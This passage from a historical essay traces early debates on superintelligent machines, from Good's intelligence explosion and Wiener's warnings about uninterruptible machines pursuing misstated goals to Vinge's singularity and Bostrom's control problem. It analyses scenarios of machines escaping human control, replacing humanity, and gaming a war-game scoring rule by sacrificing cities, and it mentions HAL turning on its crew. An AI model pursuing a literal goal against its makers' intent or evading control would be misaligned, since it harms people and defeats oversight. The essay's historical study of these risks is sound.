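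Good's paragraph is therefore not quite a proof. It contains a definition, one short inference that needs further support, and a confident prediction about what happens when the inference is repeated. Good's own doubts were about whether anyone would build the first machine within the twentieth century, which he rated only "more probable than not" in his conclusions. He attached no probability to the explosion, which he thought would follow once the machine was built.

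### Bowden's objection

B. V. Bowden, a British scientist who had worked on selling early computers, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good had heard a similar remark at an engineers' meeting. He took this as a sign that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion'".

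Good conceded to Bowden that building a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost. Parents have no comparable option, because doubling what they spend on a child would not make the child more intelligent than Newton.

So the reply depends on the doubling, which Good did not justify in the paper. His 1962 example of the baby and the baby Newton shows what he had in mind. Ordinary and exceptional people have brains similar in size and kind, so the difference between them cannot be very expensive. This is a fair point about the gap between an average person and Newton, but ultraintelligence means far surpassing Newton. No brain has done that, so there is no example from which to estimate the cost.

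Some of Good's figures also count against the idea that more equipment is enough. In the IBM lecture he noted that a chimpanzee has almost as many neurons in its cortex as a person. In 1965 he cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If whales are in fact less intelligent than people, then a brain can have three times as many neurons as ours and still fall short of human intelligence. The difference must lie largely in how the neurons are arranged, which a designer has to discover and cannot buy.

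### The machine Good had in mind

Most of the 1965 paper is about how an ultraintelligent machine might be built. Good did not promise a blueprint, but he expected the first such machine to contain a vast network of artificial neurons, supported by an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system. The network would have to be "ultraparallel", meaning that many of its parts would work at the same time. He expected electronic parts to become perhaps a million times faster than neurons, but the cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, so speed alone would not be enough. To connect so many units without wires, he suggested that each artificial neuron might carry a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. The strength of the connection between two neurons would depend on how accurately they were tuned to each other.

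Good thought that recall was the most impressive thing about human memory. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, which a machine of his day could already store. Finding the right one was much harder. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, each more or less strongly associated. A computer that works through them one list at a time is slow to find the word that best fits a handful of clues, while a person can do it in a moment.

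To explain how, Good modified a theory by the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large set of neurons that keep one another firing for up to about half a second. His student P. M. Milner pointed out that some neurons must also inhibit others, or the activity would spread through the whole cortex. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups within an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Together with the current thought and sensory input, they determine which assembly fires next. Two ideas are associated when their assemblies have subassemblies in common.

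Good tested the theory on the mathematician Alexander Aitken's ability to recite several hundred digits of π. Suppose that Aitken had one assembly for each of the ten digits. Different digits follow 6 at different points, so the assembly for 6 cannot select the next digit by itself. But six digits in a row may be enough. If no run of six occurs twice in the stretch he has memorised, each run has only one possible successor. For example, 415926 leads to 5. After Aitken says the 6, most of its subassemblies are still active. Fewer survive from the 2 before it, fewer again from the 9, and only the most durable from the 4. This mixture records which digits he has said and in what order, and it sets off the assembly for 5. The theory also predicts that if Aitken recited slowly enough, the older subassemblies would die out and he would lose his place. The speed at which this happened would reveal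 how long subassemblies last.

Learning, on this theory, is a change in the strength of the connections between neurons. Good proposed that a connection in the machine should have a small chance of strengthening by one step whenever it contributed to a success, and a small chance of weakening by one step if it went unused for some time. The changes had to be random and rare, or the network would change too quickly to be useful. A human teacher would give rewards and punishments, much as with a child. Good thought the work would be easier if the machine were something of a robot, with eyes and limbs, because a robot's activity is concrete. His proposal is close to Turing's plan for teaching a machine, except that it used a network of neurons instead of indexes of experiences, and Turing's machine was to have no hands or feet.

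The machine also had to be very good at handling ordinary language, at first so that people could teach it quickly and later so that it could teach them. Good argued that this required it to store meanings rather than wordings. He supposed that people can express each proposition in a hundred ways. A memory that linked wordings would then need 10,000 links (100 × 100) to associate two propositions, while a memory that linked meanings would need one. He thought this was why people remember what they have read but forget how the author put it.

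The intelligence explosion does not depend on this theory. Good declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He used the theory to make the first machine believable. It is thin evidence, since Good reported no experiment of his own and described his approach as speculative throughout. He hoped the discussion would contribute to psychology even if the first ultraintelligent machine did not use a neural network.

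### A million Keyneses

A network on this scale would be very expensive, so Good tried to estimate the machine's value. The economist C. F. Carter had put the value to the world of his fellow economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine was by definition worth far more than Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". Because the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he suggested valuing it at a "megakeynes", or a million times Keynes's value.

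He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of Keynes's value, to build it. The sums are then:

- Keynes: £10¹¹
- the machine: 10⁶ × £10¹¹ = £10¹⁷
- the outlay: 10⁻³ × £10¹¹ = £10⁸, or £100 million

The project breaks even when the chance of success multiplied by the value of the machine equals the outlay. That happens at 10⁸ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁹, or one chance in a thousand million. (A widely used online transcription of the paper gives Good's own figure as "108", with a note to check the superscript. No probability can be greater than 1, so a minus sign has evidently dropped out. If he wrote 10⁻⁸, he was allowing a margin of ten over the break-even chance.)

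Good put the cost of an artificial neuron at ten dollars, and the cost of simulating all the neurons of a man at about a hundred billion dollars. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, £100 million (a millikeynes) would have paid for only 28 million neurons, roughly one for every 360 in the brain. He remarked that it might be difficult to raise even this much "without first building the machine!"

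The calculation leaves out the uncertain sign of the machine's value. Suppose a machine that works has a probability q, which Good did not estimate, of being as harmful as it would otherwise have been valuable. The expected value of success is then 1 − 2q megakeynes. If q is zero, Good's break-even chance is unchanged. If q is 0.4, the chance of success has to be five times higher, which is still minute. If q is 0.5, the expected value is zero, and no chance of success justifies any spending. Above 0.5, a higher chance of success makes the project a worse investment. Because Good put such an enormous value on the machine, the case for funding it depends almost entirely on whether people believe it will probably be beneficial, and very little on its chance of success.

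### Why survival depended on the machine

The first sentence of the paper is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." It is a surprising thing to read from someone who, six years earlier, had named extermination as one of two possible outcomes. Good moved on at once to the design of the machine, and nowhere in the paper did he argue for his opening claim at any length. (He later took it back.)

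His reasons have to be pieced together from passing remarks. He wrote that the machines would create social problems but might be able to solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men". Microbes presumably stand for disease, the first subject in which he had promised giant strides in 1962. He did not say which of men's problems he meant. War would be the natural candidate, since Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, but he did not mention war. In the 1962 chapter he had imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves into one, which opened a possible route to world government.

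Together, these points make the argument that people face dangers they are not clever enough to deal with, and that something cleverer could. This would also explain why Good used the word "early". If the danger of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, a thirty-year delay would mean a 26 per cent chance that nobody survived to see the machine. Good gave no such figure, and without one the reader cannot tell whether haste is wise, because building the machine sooner leaves less time to make sure it is safe.

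Good did see dangers in the machine itself. After putting a price on it, he raised "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant", and asked whether a machine might feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. He thought people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them. He admitted that some readers might find all this fanciful, but said it seemed "very real and urgent" to him. Even so, he gave these questions only a few sentences before returning to the problem of how to build an ultraintelligent machine.

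## Wiener: the danger of fast machines with the wrong goal

Good's paper was about a machine far cleverer than any person. Five years earlier, in a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener had argued that machines could be "both effective and dangerous" without surpassing human intelligence. He did not suppose that they would design their own successors.

Wiener reasoned that a learning machine can find strategies its makers did not foresee and carry them out faster than people can follow. By the time people understand what it is doing, it may be too late to object. If the goal they gave it differs from what they want, it will pursue the goal as they stated it.

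### The program that beat its programmer

People who thought a machine could do only what its makers had put into it also concluded that humans could always step in and change what it was doing. Wiener's main evidence against them was IBM's checkers program, written by Arthur Samuel (1901–1990), a computer scientist at the company who soon became Wiener's critic.

Checkers has too many lines of play for anyone to work through them all, and Wiener doubted that a good player should try. He pointed out that Nelson won at sea by exploiting his enemies' known inexperience rather than preparing for a perfect opponent. The program similarly relied on rules of thumb. It scored each legal move on a few factors, such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, and played the highest-scoring move.

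In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book of 1964, Wiener explained that such a program learns by changing the weight of each factor. In his example, the weights for command, mobility and pieces change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. Suppose that one move gains a unit of command, while another gains a unit of mobility and two of pieces. Under the old weights the first move scores 9 and the second 12, so the program plays the second. Then it reviews its past games and finds that the new weights fit its wins better. The first move now scores 10 and the second 7, so in the same position the program plays the first. No one instructed the program to give command more weight; it derived the change from the record of its games, including its opponents' moves.

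Because the program could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play, Wiener concluded in 1960 that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This overstates the case. The program could beat Samuel at checkers, but he could stop it whenever he liked, and all it could do was choose moves. Wiener also reported in the book that Samuel was no checkers expert, and that Samuel beat the program again after more instruction and practice. The program is good evidence that a machine can do things its maker did not foresee, but Wiener needed another argument to show why that would be dangerous.

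### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener conceded that people might in principle understand any machine they built, but he saw no reason why they should do so in less time than the machine took to finish its work. Machines already worked much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, and automatic programming hid many of the intermediate steps even from the designer. People's criticism of a machine could therefore be correct but come too late to matter.

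Wiener explained this with an idea from cybernetics. People act by feedback, meaning they do something, see what happens and adjust. To prevent a disaster, they need to be able to change a machine's course and to know in time that they should. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

Wiener's example from business was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It may make enough unsellable bottles to bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but suppose the factory makes a million bottles a month and sells 600,000. After six months the owner has 2.4 million unsold bottles. If the factory worked twice as fast and sales stayed the same, he would have 8.4 million, three and a half times as many, because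 all the extra output would go unsold.

The factory runs slowly enough for its owner to walk into the warehouse and count the bottles, but he fails because he does not look. Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns. The boy can see the water rising, but he does not know the spell to stop the broom, and he might drown before he finds it in his master's books. Speed makes both problems worse, but a slow machine can also do great damage if nobody is watching it or nobody knows how to turn it off.

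### Getting what you asked for

Wiener had been worrying for years about machines that, like the broom and the factory, do as they are told. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay he wrote for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the paper never printed. In it he predicted that machines would do what people actually ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

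Wiener's favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple get a talisman that grants wishes, and they ask for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. They wish for their son to come back, something knocks at the door, and they use the last wish to send it away. Wiener thought the danger of magic in such stories was that it grants what people ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend". He expected automation to be just as literal, especially when the machines could learn.

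His most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it likely that somebody would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. Somebody would have to define what counts as winning those games. If the rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

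Suppose, for example, a war game gives 3 points for each enemy base destroyed and takes away 1 for each city lost. A cautious plan destroys four bases, loses no cities and scores 12. A reckless one destroys twenty bases, loses forty cities and scores 60 − 40 = 20, so the machine picks it. If each lost city took away 2 points instead, the reckless plan would score −20 and the machine would pick the cautious one. The programmer can easily correct the rules after seeing the plan, but must do so before the machine carries it out.

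Wiener gave two reasons why even a competent general might set the value of a city too low. First, nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there were no experts, and the hunger, disease and demoralisation that would follow could only be guessed at. Second, the armed forces and the missile companies had reasons to underestimate the damage, because much of their purpose would disappear if nuclear war was simply suicide.

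Wiener also gave a deeper reason to expect badly stated goals. A machine can learn only if there is a clear test of whether it has done well. Checkers has one, because even a child can see who won, but somebody has to invent a test for war, business or translation before a machine can learn them. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener warned people to make sure that the test was what they really wanted and "not a formalization of what you want". People usually find out what they want by looking at partial results and changing their minds, which they can't do if the machine runs to the end without inspection.

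The best-known sentence of the 1960 article combines this argument with the one about speed. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes the sentence as an early version of what researchers now call value alignment, the problem of giving machines goals that match human ones. *Toward Ethical AIED*, a 2022 work on AI in education, calls the warning "to date largely disregarded".

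### The clever slave

Wiener saw a danger in machines' obedience, but he also argued that they might not obey. He compared people who build intelligent machines to slaveholders, who want a slave to be both clever enough to help with their work and obedient. But he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), he made the same comparison in the proceedings of a philosophy meeting at New York University.

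Wiener did not explain why intelligence and obedience conflict. Perhaps he meant that a master gets the full benefit of a clever slave only by letting him use his own judgement instead of checking everything he does, and then even a loyal slave makes decisions that the master may not understand. But this shows only that *complete* intelligence and *complete* obedience conflict, and most people would settle for less of both. The historical evidence is also thin, since Wiener named no Greek slave who dominated his master, and a master could still sell a slave however good his advice was.

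The slave is dangerous because he has wishes of his own, whereas the broom is dangerous because it has none and goes on fetching water. Popular writing tended to treat these as one danger. Burck's *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster in the same sentence, as examples of one ancient fear. Wiener did not clearly separate the two dangers either, which left him open to attack.

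### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the main passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Unless it malfunctions, he argued, it puts out only what somebody has put in. Its apparent intentions are those its programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. He said that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

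Samuel's reply takes his program's learning into account. He gave the program the aim of winning and wrote the rule by which it changed its weights. If it came to give more weight to command of the board, that was because command helped it win. Such a program cannot acquire an aim that competes with its programmer's, so it cannot rebel as a slave can. His view also has a healthy practical consequence. If a machine does harm, the person who chose its aim and wrote its rules cannot blame the machine.

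The claim that a machine has no will holds up well even for a machine that has learned its behaviour, if it is like Samuel's program, in which learning changed the weights but never the aim. This defeats the comparison with a slave, at least if readers take the comparison literally. But it doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner even though it has no will.

The claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody has put it in is true only if the games the program played count as input. Wiener noted in the book that a learning machine "absorbs part of its playing personality from its opponent". If Samuel had run the same program against different people, it might have ended up with different weights. Wiener added that if Samuel had foreseen all of the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it.

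Samuel's claim about intentions is the least convincing part of his reply. A subsidiary intention can follow from the programmer's instructions even if the programmer doesn't want it. In the war game, the plan that sacrifices forty cities follows strictly from the points system, and the person who wrote that system would be horrified by it. Samuel was right that the machine's aim came from its programmer, but this does not make the machine safe, just as the couple with the monkey's paw were not safe from a wish they had made themselves.

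A machine might also learn its aims. Turing's pupil was supposed to end up wanting whatever had regularly gone with pleasure, so its aims would depend on how its teacher used the keys. A teacher who meant to reward good play might accidentally reward flattery. Samuel could still say that people wrote the learning rule and pressed the keys, but not that the programmer had specified the machine's intentions in advance.

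Samuel argued that anyone who thinks a machine can have a will must believe either in magic or that people are mechanical too. Turing would have chosen the second option, since he had argued on the radio that the brain is a sort of machine. Wiener leaned the same way, writing that Samuel's program learned by a method "no different in principle" from a person's. But Wiener's warning didn't depend on this choice, because a machine that makes too many bottles can bankrupt its owner whether or not people have free will.

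### What Samuel and Wiener agreed on

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a paper about automatic machinery that Wiener had written in 1952. In his notes, Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed, but he thought the 1960 article showed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He regretted that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In one draft he accused those who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

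Yet Samuel quoted one of Wiener's conclusions from 1952 and called it still valid. Wiener had written that machines threatened people as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not through any independent will. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes a similar view from 1950, when he described machines as "helpless by themselves" and warned about the people who might use them to control others. He still held this view in 1964, when U.S. News & World Report asked him about machines smarter than people. He replied that it would be "suicide", not assassination by the machine, if people let themselves be outsmarted.

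Wiener and Samuel agreed that the danger came from people. They disagreed about how great it was, and Samuel's 1981 verdict is hard to assess. He could point to two decades in which computers had done a great deal of good and no machine had taken over. But Wiener's strongest warning was about machines that people could not interrupt, above all in nuclear war, and the absence of such a war is little evidence of what would happen if a machine were in charge of one. Samuel also noted that computers were by then a million times faster than the brain. He took this as a sign of progress, but Wiener's argument from speed depends on machines being faster than people.

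### A handle in the car

Wiener wanted people to stay in the feedback loop. He did not want to stop them building computers, and he told his interviewer that the knowledge was irreversible in any case. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He thought a translating machine should offer several versions of a sentence and let an expert choose among them, and a medical machine should help a doctor find the relevant signs but need not complete the diagnosis. In the interview he said that a military machine should show people what would happen if they pressed the button in many circumstances, and especially when not to press it.

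Wiener had less faith in fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. An engineer who knows that a pump may burst can design it to empty itself instead. But engineers can't design such a safeguard against a danger that nobody has recognised, and Wiener thought that a remote threat to the whole human race might go unrecognised until it was too late.

Keeping a person involved slows the machine down, and people often use machines because they are fast. A translation can usually wait for an expert to read it, but a government that believes missiles are on their way may decide that it cannot wait for anyone. Wiener's remedy is hardest to apply in the case that worried him most, and he did not say how to solve this problem. He sometimes asked for more foresight instead, writing in the book that designers must "foresee all steps of the process". This was a strange demand, because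 he had argued for years that learning machines take steps nobody foresees.

People might also give up control without any pressure from the machine. Wiener complained about "gadget worshipers", who hand decisions to machines out of laziness or to avoid responsibility. He expected the official who pressed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience this way. This partly explains how machines could go from outstripping people to controlling them, a step Turing left unexplained. People who are anxious to get rid of a decision may hand it over without being forced to, even to a machine that is not very good at making it.

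Wiener expected machines to keep improving. They had already moved from fixed policies to policies that improved with learning, and he saw no definite limit to how many more levels engineers could add. This resembles the ladder of learning procedures that Good had described in 1959. But Good went on to predict an explosion, while Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. When an interviewer asked him in 1964 whether machines might learn more than people, he answered "certainly not for a long time, if ever". Good also wrote that human survival depended on building the ultraintelligent machine early, whereas Wiener thought it naive to assume that the faster people rushed to use their new powers, the better the result would be.

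## How the argument reached the modern debate, 1965 to 2014

Wiener died in March 1964, the year before Good's paper came out. Over the next fifty years, a few AI researchers, science-fiction writers and philosophers took up the idea of machines that improve themselves, and most of them changed it. Some had read Good, while others seem to have arrived at the idea independently. Most of Good's own warnings gradually disappeared from the discussion.

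### Minsky and Clarke

In September 1966, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and could recognise an improvement. He saw no reason why a machine could not meet both conditions and then treat its own improvement as another problem to solve. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once people had written better ones. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage.

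Minsky's starting point is easier to reach than Good's. Good began with a machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual work, while Minsky needed only a program that understands programs, even if it might be very bad at law or poetry. But a program can recognise some improvements, such as becoming a better physicist, only through slow experiments. Minsky did not say in the passage how long such tests would take, so he gave no more reason than Good did to expect the process to be rapid.

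He was also unsure whether people could keep control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". The novelist Arthur C. Clarke called that phrase ominous when he quoted it in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968). Clarke drew on both Minsky and Good. He described the explosion as a chain reaction in which each generation of computers might last only a few months, and he quoted Good's remark that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, which had once helped people to "keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals. He imagined an Earth where perhaps a million people remained and humans were no longer the dominant species.

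Good's argument had therefore reached a mass-market magazine within three years, though Clarke quoted the line about the last invention without Good's proviso about docility. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick also consulted Good for that year's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Kubrick had written with Clarke. The film's computer, HAL 9000, turns on its crew but never designs a successor, so the film showed audiences people losing control of a machine but not an intelligence explosion.

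### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who developed a mathematical theory of learning from data, gave the idea its first worked-out model. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) described milestones that included a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science, and finally machines with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. Solomonoff admitted that self-improvement had gone badly so far. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had failed to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

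To estimate how fast the last stage would go, he used three quantities:

- c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
- R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's budget at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.

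Two equations connect them:

- dc/dt = Rx. The community grows by whatever the budget will buy.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community.

In 1985 a dollar bought twice as much computing power every four years. Solomonoff therefore set A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of size 1 would keep up that pace. A community of size 2 doubles x in two years, and one of size 4 does it in a single year. Putting the equations together gives

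dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because growth depends on c² rather than c, the doubling time eventually halves with each doubling instead of staying constant, so an endless series of doublings fits into a limited time. Once the community reaches ten times its original size, the next doubling takes about seven months, the one after that takes three and a half, and c becomes infinite about fourteen months after passing 10. By Solomonoff's figures, c takes 4.62 years to go from 1 to infinity if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

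He then estimated that hardware equal to one brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Somebody who then spent $10 million a year (R = 0.1) would reach the "infinity point" in about 11 more years.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. When one appears in science, he wrote, it usually means that the equations no longer hold. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling. Past falls had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had yet discovered, he had "only a faith based on performance of the past". But he thought a hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely. People might then have to absorb in one year as much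 new science and technology as the previous century had produced, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers.

The machine scientists in these equations need not be cleverer than people. Their community becomes more productive because it grows, and it grows because its members keep getting cheaper. Self-improvement was one of Solomonoff's milestones, but it plays no part in the equations. Solomonoff's mechanism therefore differs from Good's, and it could work even if intelligence had the ceiling that Good worried about in 1962. But it requires an assumption that Good's did not: doubling the number of researchers will always double the rate at which computing gets cheaper, however hard the remaining problems are.

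Solomonoff was mostly cheerful about the result. He worried about "future shock", but he expected machines to explain new technologies to people and to predict the effects of social policies. He wrote that people would be foolish to use a technology that no machine could explain to them.

### Moravec's heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a darker case for building intelligent machines. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he conceded that such machines threaten human existence, since even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competition. He still thought people had "very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argued that a deadly virus, a large asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy a culture that stayed as it was, while a culture that grew fast enough had some chance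 of surviving forever.

The arithmetic behind that last claim is sound. If a culture faces a 10 per cent chance of destruction every century, its chance of lasting fifty centuries is about 1 in 200, and it is certain to perish eventually. If growth instead halves the danger each century, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the culture's chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent.

The argument is weaker as a reason to hurry. Most of the dangers Moravec named are rare or extremely distant; the sun, for example, will not swell for billions of years. Delaying the machines by thirty years to make them safer would add very little to the risk from asteroids. Good's claim that human survival depended on building the machine early had the same weakness.

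Moravec wrote about the survival of "our culture", whereas Good had written about the survival of "man". If machines carry on the culture, they are humanity's children, as Moravec's title suggests, and human extinction need not count as defeat. But although parents generally hope their children will outlive them, few would let their children shorten the parents' lives for that reason.

### Von Neumann's word and Vinge's wall

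The word "singularity" entered the debate indirectly. In mathematics it means a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam (1958), a fellow mathematician and friend of von Neumann, wrote the obituary *John von Neumann*. In it he recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which made it look as if history was heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was summarising the conversation, so the words may be his own, and he did not mention thinking machines in that sentence. It comes straight after von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) nevertheless credits von Neumann with introducing the concept.

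Vinge seems to have come up with the word "singularity" independently of Ulam. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he said that he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and wrote a short piece about it for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He said he looked for precursors only a decade later, for his NASA talk. He thought von Neumann's idea was "not quite the same thing", because his own depended on technology creating something smarter than people. In *Omni*, he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and complained that it made realistic fiction set more than a century ahead impossible to write, unless the author included a nuclear war in between.

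Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's paragraph with its proviso and added an argument about speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to do this much faster still would be as different from people as people are from animals. Good's explosion starts with a machine, but Vinge thought that a computer network might also "wake up", or that people might become superhuman through biology or a close enough connection with computers.

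Vinge did not think governments could prevent any of this, because every advance in automation gives whoever makes it first an economic, military or artistic advantage. Cade, a writer whom lukeprog quotes, had made a similar argument in 1966, predicting that nations would have to hand major decisions to intelligent machines or be dominated by nations that did. Turing had not explained how machines that surpassed people would come to control them, and rivalry between states is one plausible explanation.

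Vinge's most famous addition was the claim that the future after the singularity can't be foreseen. Solomonoff had treated his infinity as a sign that the model had failed, but Vinge described the singularity itself as "a point where our models must be discarded". If people could predict everything a much cleverer mind would do, it would hardly be much cleverer. They can still predict some things, just as a weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can confidently predict who will win. Even Vinge thought that human extinction was possible and that minds after the singularity would merge and divide as they exchanged information. He also thought that people could still choose the starting conditions, though he admitted that, as with setting off an avalanche, nobody might know which push was the right one.

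### From a mailing list to *Superintelligence*

During the 1990s the discussion moved to the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 for people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among its members, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two younger men who later founded institutes.

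Yudkowsky was about 20 when he took up the subject in 1999. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, citing the enormous good it could do. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes him as a former evangelist for superintelligence who later changed his mind radically. Good had wanted machines that aimed to serve people, but he did not explain how to make them. In 1982 Good suggested that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to settle ethics, since philosophers had failed to do so in 2,500 years. Yudkowsky came to think instead that the machine's goals had to be right before anyone switched it on, because an intelligence explosion might leave no time to correct them.

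*Transhumanism and AI* recounts that Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was writing about superintelligence in transhumanist journals by 1997 and in 2002 published an influential paper on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's whole future. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that one of his earliest recruits, Anders Sandberg, was a fellow Extropian.

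In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom restated Good's argument at book length. He defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. This is slightly less demanding than Good's definition, which required a machine to surpass every person at everything, and it also covers enhanced people and copies of brains running on computers. But *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, points out that an explosion needs superiority only in the tasks that raise intelligence. This is also true of Good's version, because a machine that excelled at designing machines and could do nothing else would be enough to start the explosion.

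Bostrom was less certain than Good that the explosion would happen. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), their account of the survey, they wrote that people "might" generate growth well beyond human ability and "perhaps" accelerating growth, where Good had written "unquestionably". Bostrom treated the speed of takeoff as an open question that depended partly on a system's recalcitrance, his term for how strongly it resists further improvement.

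Bostrom's main addition was a reason to doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that intelligence and goals vary independently, so making a machine more intelligent does nothing to improve its aims. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with the Kantian view that more rational beings understand morality better and act on it more reliably, which implies that an ultraintelligent machine should also be unusually good. Wiener had already warned that an effective machine could pursue the wrong purpose, but he was thinking about the machines of his own time, and Bostrom applied the warning to Good's intelligence explosion.

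### Three attitudes

Moravec, Vinge and Bostrom agreed that machines could far surpass people, but they gave very different advice. Moravec thought that people had little choice but to build their successors, and that doing so was good for the culture. Vinge believed that the change would come if it was possible at all, and that people could not predict what followed. Bostrom saw a control problem that people had to solve before they built the machine, because they might not get a second attempt.

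Bostrom and Moravec disagree about values, so better evidence about computers would not settle their dispute. They could agree on every forecast and still differ over whether a future full of clever machines but without people was a success. Bostrom and Vinge disagree about what people can know. If people can know nothing about a mind beyond the singularity, they cannot check a solution to the control problem in advance, and Bostrom's programme is hopeless. The programme is possible only on a weaker reading of Vinge, in which people cannot foresee what the machine will do but can have some grounds for knowing what it will aim at. Vinge's remarks about starting conditions fit the weaker reading better.

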